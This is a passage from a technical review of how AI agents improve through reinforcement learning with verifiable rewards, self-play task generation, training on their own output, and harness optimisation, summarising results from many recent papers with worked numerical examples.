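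**A weaker model can gain little from a stronger model's notes.** In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton and colleagues gave the small Qwen model notes written by the stronger GLM. Even when GLM had followed the instructions to write and check programs, Qwen's saving on familiar rules was 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Qwen was also told how to use the programs, its saving rose to 34%, still less than half of GLM's.

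Stronger models don't always benefit more from skills. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a separate model to manage an agent's skills, which added 9.5 points on AlfWorld with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and 7.9 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In SkillsBench, human-written skills added only 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model tested, but GLM 5.1, which scored slightly below average without skills, gained the most, at 25.7 points.

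When better notes no longer help, the remaining option is to change the model itself. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves on the same stream. On unfamiliar rules, where no form of memory had saved a measurable amount, the trained model spent 29% less than the untrained one.

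## Reading the improvement curve of training on verifiable rewards

Training stores what works in the model's weights, so the agent can use a lesson without retrieving it. The standard method for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The reward comes from an answer key or a test suite, not from a majority vote among the model's own answers, which can reward a mistake that most of them share. The baseline is the model before training, given the same number of attempts at each problem.

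### One round of training

In each round, the model writes several answers to every problem in a batch, and the checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the others for the same problem. If *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, the answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

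The update raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

Suppose the coding agent writes eight patches for one bug and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing patch has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing patch has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

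| Passing patches out of 8 | Advantage of each passing patch | Advantage of each failing patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight patches pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with very hard and very easy bugs. If the agent fixes a bug 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. If it fixes a bug 95% of the time, 66% of groups contain no failure. The agent learns most from bugs it fixes sometimes. Training gradually turns these into bugs it fixes every time, so with a fixed set of problems, there is less and less left to learn from.

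GRPO also limits each update by ceasing to reward a word once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A word with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60% in one update, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit keeps training stable but slows the spread of rare ideas. A variant called DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% to keep answers more varied.

### The saturating curve

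Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how scores rise during such training. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset and fitted the curve

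R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ]

Here *C* is the computation used so far and *R₀* is the starting score. *A* is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited computation. *Cₘ* is the midpoint, where the model has made half its total gain, and *B* is the steepness of the rise. For ScaleRL, the recipe they recommend, the fitted ceiling was 0.610, the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.92. These values give the following progress.

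| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 2,542 | 50% |
| 5,084 | 79% |
| 10,168 | 93% |
| 20,336 | 98% |

Each row uses twice as much computation as the one before, but the extra gain shrinks from 29 percentage points to 14 and then 5.

Three changes to this recipe raised the ceiling.

| Setting | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard settings | 2,542 | 0.610 |
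| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

The runs with larger batches and longer answers improved more slowly at first but finished higher. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 90% of its gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers has made 34%. Someone who compared the two at that point would choose the standard setting, which has the lower ceiling.

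Khatri and colleagues tested smaller design choices in two ways and got different results. When they added changes one at a time to a basic recipe, several raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO's training formula with either of two alternatives also raised it a lot. Leaving out groups with uniform results and dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time gave smaller improvements. But when they removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, which was the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Most removals only made training slower. The components apparently compensate for one another, so a flaw that lowers the ceiling of a weak recipe may only slow training in a good one.

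A technical fault can also look like a limit of the model. When 10–15% of answers in the standard batches ran past the length limit, training typically became unstable, and the score fell and did not recover. It's worth checking the log for cut-off answers before concluding that a model has learned all it can.

### Predicting a later score from an early fit

To make a forecast, Khatri and colleagues scored the model every 100 training steps and discarded the scores from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and follows a different pattern. They then tried many combinations of ceiling and midpoint, found the best steepness for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. In their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score followed the predicted curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

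This test was easier than it sounds because little gain was left to predict. Based on the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, but the score levelled off near 0.65.

A plateau is much harder to predict from a run that hasn't begun to flatten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the first 200 steps with the saturating curve and with a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost identical over those steps, so the early scores could not have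 shown which one each model would follow. They then trained both models to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The maths model stayed closer to the straight line, while the maths-and-code model levelled off as the saturating curve predicted.

The forecasts were also less reliable on coding and planning tasks than on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues forecast performance on problems from the same dataset as the training problems, so their success doesn't show that a curve can predict performance on other kinds of work.

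What the model learned before RL also affects the curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them examples of worked-out move sequences, and then ran RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they too fitted a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points.

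Chess models that predicted human moves better after pretraining scored higher after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more data also tended to have steeper RL curves, with a correlation of 0.84. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 stages of its pretraining. A flat RL curve may therefore mean that the model needs more pretraining, particularly if the compute budget is small. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

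### Falling answer diversity

Training makes some answers more likely and others rarer, which could cause a plateau in two ways. If all eight answers to a problem take the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the model learns nothing when they do. The model may also stop trying the approaches that would solve the remaining problems.

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before maths training and another 16 after it, and had a language model group them by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used only one of them in all 16 answers. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers took an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these approaches were probably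 not new, since a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing an approach that the model uses 5% of the time.

Researchers often measure diversity by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy fell in every run by Khatri and colleagues, but it didn't predict how well a run would do. The small-batch and large-batch runs lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, but the large-batch run did much better on other tests.

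Restoring the lost variety at answer time doesn't undo the effect either. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled a trained model's words more randomly until its entropy matched the original model's. With many attempts, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the original.

### The case for elicitation

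Yue and colleagues use that result as part of a broader argument that RL mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

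They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On held-out problems, pass@1 almost stopped rising after step 150, although it kept climbing on the training problems. Pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 held-out problems. The original model could solve 69% of these problems within 256 attempts, and RL had made only a small part of that ability reliable. So even if RL can only elicit abilities the model already has, that limit doesn't explain why pass@1 levelled off at 28%.

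The trained models mostly solved problems that the original models could also solve. Of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, an original model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original model missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

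Their results include exceptions to this pattern. When they compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, an easier set of problems, every trained model scored slightly higher than the original at pass@256 (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). The clearest losses came with longer training.

### Lucky guesses and correct reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on such a test is still weak evidence that a model can reach the answers by reasoning.

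In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model graded each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades on difficult problems by hand.

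The original model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary measure as the number of attempts grew. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less clear on two easier tests, and it had no lead on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes physics and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

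They also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose the model reasons correctly 30% of the time. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. In a large group, solutions with correct reasoning have an average advantage of +1.00, and those with flawed reasoning average −0.43. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.20. In their training run, many correct answers to easy questions still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

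This evidence is also limited, because the main comparison involves one pair of models and the judge may prefer the style of reasoning that RL produces. When Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand, they found that lucky guesses explained little of the original model's success. Among 25 grade-school problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correctly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five of the six hard problems they could judge clearly. They also saw the original models catch up on coding tests, which are hard to pass by guessing.

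### The case for expansion

Some experiments have found that RL lets models solve a wider range of problems. One of them, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, according to Khatri and colleagues. ProRL reported solution strategies that the original model did not have, but Wen and colleagues note that it also reported a loss of coverage, measured by pass@*k*. In the competition-maths run in the table above, longer training reduced coverage, so the length of training can't be the whole explanation. The variety of tasks may also matter.

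Using tools may help because it gives the model new information while it works. *Elicitation or Expansion* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that RL on tool use can increase the range of tasks an agent solves. The agents appear to get better at gathering information step by step. The paper's own experiments showed that an improved harness can raise pass@1 without a matching rise in coverage.

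Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same trained model. It usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 than the original model, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training lifted pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%, and pass@1 went up as well, from 3.8% to 9.9%. The effect on pass@1024 also depended on the training data. On one coding benchmark, it rose or fell depending on whether the model was trained on maths alone or on both maths and code.

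Their explanation is that pass@*k* depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in *k* attempts. If a model uses the right strategy for a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts is 10%. Without adding or removing any strategy, RL on other problems could raise that chance to 87% by making the strategy 20 times as common, or lower it to 0.5% by making the strategy 20 times as rare.

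A rise in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned something new, and a fall doesn't prove that it has lost an ability altogether. But a rise does mean that a task the model couldn't solve in about a thousand attempts has become solvable, which counts as expansion for anyone who can't run millions of attempts. Much of the dispute comes from using "expansion" to mean both a new strategy and a newly solvable task.

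### What controlled experiments add

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) from scratch, using only synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on one of four ranges of difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

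On problems of up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations. The original models could still solve some of these given many attempts. Training on already familiar problems left no room to expand what the models could solve, and much harder problems produced too few successes to learn from.

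A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, RL could not teach the models to solve problems in that setting. With 1%, RL taught them to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples in that setting took only two operations each.

Chess lets researchers measure a model's probability of playing each legal move, instead of inferring it from whether any of *k* attempts succeeds. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

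These experiments show most clearly that the same RL method can produce either elicitation or expansion, depending on the problems and on pretraining. Their main weakness is that the models were small. The arithmetic models had 100 million parameters and the chess models had at most 1 billion, so the thresholds of 1% exposure and 11 to 14 operations may not apply to large models.

### What has kept the curve rising

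Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. As the model improves, the developer should retest it and replace the problems that have become easy. Adding a stage of ordinary training before RL, on problems near the limit of the model's ability, also helped. On the hardest arithmetic problems, this combination beat RL alone by 10.8% with the same amount of computation.

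To encourage more exploration, Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32. The resulting model had a higher pass@128 than the one trained with eight answers, despite training for only 220 steps, but the original model still overtook it when given enough attempts. The benefit probably depends on the extra computation, because the curve barely changed when Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of answers fixed and spread them over fewer problems.

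**Adaptive sampling** lets a developer use extra attempts where they are most useful. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 answers includes a correct one 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that standard RL improves hard problems less than easy ones, and that adaptive sampling can help the model learn from the hard ones.

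Replacing uniform groups is not enough on its own. DAPO replaces them by drawing more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, but it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms and had the lowest pass@256 on held-out problems.

If a model never solves a problem, RL has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@*k* to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, adds guidance from a teacher, and then runs RL to make the new reasoning reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The improvement depended on the teacher's knowledge as well as the models' own attempts, so it doesn't show that the models could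 have learned, without a teacher, to solve a wider range of problems.

More attempts can't replace such help indefinitely. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of one success. Training first on an easier problem that leads up to the hard one usually takes less compute, and some systems generate these easier problems themselves.

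## Keeping a supply of tasks the agent can still learn from

An agent stops learning from a fixed set of training tasks once it solves each one either every time or never. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. After about 4 million attempted proofs, the model had not proved 1,346 of the theorems.

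### Why tasks of middling difficulty give the strongest signal

Let *p* be the chance that the agent solves a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p). To see what this has to do with learning, write *p* in terms of its log-odds *z*:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so dp/dz = p(1 − p)

Basic reinforcement learning moves *z* in proportion to this slope. The update is therefore largest at a success rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which flattens the curve without moving its peak or zeros.

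| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Update, relative to 50% | The same with GRPO, for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A task can produce large updates without teaching the agent anything useful. An agent guessing coin tosses succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible variance in its results, but there is nothing to learn. A useful task also needs a correct way to check answers and some pattern that carries over to other work.

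### What games provide automatically

Board games meet these conditions with almost no effort from the developer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules determine who won, so the verifier is perfect. The opponent is the same program, so it improves as fast as the player does. The program also practices the same game it will play in a match.

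Even this supply can run out. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every time, so every game earns the same reward and neither player can learn from it.

Open-ended tasks lack all of these advantages. No rule determines whether a report is good or a program well designed. There is no opponent to keep the difficulty right, so something has to invent harder tasks, and these may have little to do with the work that matters. Bailey and colleagues point out that theorem proving is a favourable case, because the proposer only has to write a statement and Lean checks the proof. For a coding task, the proposer would also have to write the tests, and for a robot it would need a goal, a simulator and a reward function. Chen and colleagues likewise find that self-play for language models works best where a program can check the answers.

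### Absolute Zero

In self-play for language models, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers. One model can play several of these roles.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python as the verifier. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. It then hides part of each remaining task, and the solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The researchers supplied only one starting program, which returns its input unchanged.

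The solver tries each new puzzle eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeded or always failed. For a puzzle with a true success rate of *p*, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when *p* is about 26%, so the reward favours puzzles somewhat harder than those with a 50% success rate, where the outcome varies most.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks, finishing 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

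Training the proposer contributed little of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, a 7-billion-parameter model finished at 45.4 instead of 46.8. A run that started with human-written programming problems scored higher on coding at first but levelled off at about the same point. The researchers also asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, but it often wrote programs that just returned the old program's result, which made the puzzles no harder.

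### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no program to check answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the answers match the label, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven answers match. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model judged whether the labels were correct.

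| Round | Average maths score | Change | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | +5.5 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | +0.7 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the third, more than half of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels are hard to avoid in this design because the Challenger is rewarded most for questions the Solver is unsure about, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

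Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round 1, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that the models were also losing diversity by training on their own output. Separating the two roles helped, because when a single model played both, its score peaked at 47.3 in round 1 and fell to 43.9 by round 4.

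*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reran R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model with a different mix of tests. The score rose from 56.8 to 65.6 in the first round, then was 66.2 in the second and 65.8 in the third. Ordinary GRPO, which needs ready-made problems with answers, reached 67.6. The paper's own method, which uses a verifier when generating hard problems, reached 69.0. On these tests, a developer who already had a set of problems would have done better with ordinary GRPO than with R-Zero's self-play.

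### What the 2026 systems changed

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for about 200 rounds and tied the invented tasks to theorems the solver hadn't proved. For each of these, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem. Another copy of the model, called the Guide, scored how relevant the new theorem was and how cleanly it was stated. The proposer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

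They also tested this design with parts removed. When the proposer couldn't see the unsolved theorems, it still produced plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An untrained proposer helped until the solver had learned nearly everything it could from the proposer's theorems. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the invented theorems ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the originals. The solver could prove many of the invented theorems, but they helped it less with the theorems it was meant to solve.

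The solver's training method also mattered. One method made the solver's answers nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward and couldn't learn, and self-play gave no advantage.

The fitted ceiling for the full system was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. The loop also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training had never proved, though with about twice as many attempts. The Guide's contribution is less certain, because it raised the fitted ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out half of the data. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model, but the comparison favours the smaller model, which trained on these theorems and had more than a thousand attempts at each, while the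 larger model had four.

For coding agents, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a loop in which one model inserts bugs into real software and then repairs them. Running the code confirms that each bug is real, and tests check the repair. A failed repair becomes a new bug to fix. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model and trains the bug-inserting model to produce bugs from which the student can learn. In one codebase, this training left the student's success rate at two in four but raised the teacher's from one in four to four in four, so the teacher had more to show the student. After two rounds, the student solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, 2.8 percentage points more than with self-play alone. Part of that improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge.

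Other systems replace difficulty with measures meant to better identify useful tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates how training on a proposed task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer if that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which several solvers disagree. It scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero on competition mathematics, though its extra round of training may explain some of the difference.

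### The learnable-information argument

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that better rewards alone can't keep these loops going. They think a loop keeps improving only if the data it generates contain more learnable information each round.

Their definition starts with a learner that has a limited size and limited computing time. Among the models *P* that such a learner could use, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*:

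|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the model, and it measures the learnable information, which is the structure that the learner can extract from the data. The other term measures what still looks random to the learner. A thousand copies of one program contain little of either, and a list of coin tosses contains randomness but no structure. The best training data have patterns complex enough to be worth learning and simple enough for this learner to find. A larger model may find patterns in data that look random to a smaller one.

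Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a model can teach itself, even though its weights already contain all the information it has, because some tasks are much easier to set than to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and breaking a program is usually easier than repairing it. The proposer can therefore set tasks that the solver has to work to solve, and training can turn that work into a reusable skill.

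The division into three roles also helps to find out why a loop has collapsed.

| Where the fault lies | What the log shows | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Tasks become trivial, repetitive or impossible | Update the proposer as the solver improves, and bring in new material |
| Verifier | Rewards rise while accuracy against true answers falls | Improve the verifier too, or correct it with true answers |
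| Solver | Training loss stops falling, or answers run out of space | Use a larger model or allow longer reasoning |

R-Zero's falling label accuracy points to the verifier. The long chains of alternatives in the theorem-proving experiment point to the proposer.

Liu, Qi and colleagues estimated how much learnable information there is in puzzles like those in *Absolute Zero*. Stronger proposers produced puzzles with more of it, and puzzles that required writing a program contained more than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated widely instead of rising, and the solver got worse.

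These results fit the argument but don't establish it, because the study didn't include a loop in which learnable information kept rising. The requirement that it keep rising may also be stricter than necessary, since gains could still accumulate steadily if every round supplied the same amount of new and useful structure. Liu, Qi and colleagues note that the measure is new and that some of the structure it counts may be irrelevant to the task.

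*SCOPE* (2026) applies the idea to open-ended tasks. Its proposer and judge read a document that the solver doesn't see, and the solver has to search for the missing information. New documents can provide more tasks, but the judge is a model and can make mistakes.

### Training on a model's own output

Self-play also trains a model on its own output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations drifted further from the original data. The researchers called this model collapse.

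Sampling alone can cause the loss of a correct approach. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual but correct approach. A sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a new model trained only on that sample would have no example of the approach to learn from.

The damage depends on whether the new data replace the old. Imagine that each generation estimates an average from its data and then generates a new batch around that estimate, which adds a random error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after *n* generations is *nv*. If the batches accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the data and adds *v*/*n*², so the total is

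v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65v

After ten generations, the variance is 10*v* if new data replaces the old and 1.55*v* if it accumulates. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that error also stays bounded under accumulation in linear regression. In their experiments, which included language models, adding synthetic data to the real data avoided collapse.

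Keeping the old data stops the errors from growing, but the model can improve only if something separates good output from bad. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested this in a loop similar to *Absolute Zero*, in which a solver predicts a program's output. In some runs, a filter admitted a puzzle only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. Accuracy before training was about 0.14.

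| Solver's reward | Final accuracy with the filter | Final accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the true output | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 |
| Agrees with its other answers | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 |

Without the filter, the proposer produced programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, so even a reward based on the true output became uninformative. Rewarding agreement taught the solver to give the same wrong answer every time. A proposer trained with true outputs sped this up, apparently because its clean, well-structured puzzles were easier to agree on.

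The filter had to be fairly strict, since accuracy was 0.65 when it let through 20% of the bad programs but 0.004 when it let through 40%. Self-play seems less tolerant of errors than training on fixed tasks, where random mistakes by the verifier mostly slow learning. Pu and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because bad puzzles that enter the training data also influence what the proposer writes next. A widening gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training was an early warning sign. When the filter let through only 5% of the bad programs, this gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy had barely changed.

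A strict filter prevented collapse, but the solver still stopped improving at about step 440. It had improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old puzzles. By step 440, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles were entering the training data, mainly because so few were of suitable difficulty. Admitting 5% of bad programs from step 150 onwards lowered accuracy at step 500 to 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict filter. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside instead. They tested only one 4-billion-parameter model on narrow programming puzzles, so larger models may run out of useful puzzles later.

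## Judging agents that rewrite their own software

An agent can also improve by rewriting the harness around its model while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers call this harness optimisation. The baseline is the same model in its original harness, with the same budget for each task.

### How an agent edits a harness

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes a company's equipment requests and keeps every department within its budget. It scored 97.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, but 75.0% with a small Gemma model. A second agent, acting as the optimiser, read the records of failed attempts and edited the harness. It wrote a fixed plan into the instructions, removed tools the job didn't need, and added a script that blocks duplicate messages to the same person. The small model then scored 98.3%, at 8% of the large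 model's cost.

In each round of this loop, the system picks a harness it has already tried and runs it on a batch of training tasks. The optimiser reads the logs, notes on the results of earlier edits, and the harness's code, then changes the code. Finally, the system scores the new harness on separate validation tasks and decides whether to keep it.

How much an agent improves depends partly on which failures its optimiser studies. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveSaddler*, found that when an optimiser worked through the training tasks in a fixed order, many of the failures it encountered remained at the end. They grouped failures by apparent cause and had the optimiser return to those that seemed most worth repairing. With the same number of task attempts, this raised the test score by 4.4 points on one benchmark and 7.5 on another. When scores level off, the optimiser may therefore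 have moved on from problems it could have fixed.

Harness edits work best on difficulties that many tasks share. Yang and colleagues tested them on seven business tasks with three small models, and scores rose significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations. Gains were larger when the tasks followed a similar workflow. The more capable small models also gained more, at 48.8% compared with 15.5% for the less capable ones. Once harness edits have fixed the shared difficulties, further progress probably depends on the model.

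### Keeping the best version or keeping an archive

The simplest loop keeps a new harness only if it beats the current best. This fails when an improvement needs two changes and the first one lowers the score. Suppose the coding agent fixes 50% of bugs. A better editing tool lowers this to 45% because the instructions still describe the old tool, but updating the instructions would then raise it to 60%. A loop that keeps only the best version discards the new tool, so it can reach 60% this way only by making both changes at once. A loop with an archive keeps the 45% version and can build on it later, though it also spends some attempts on weak versions.

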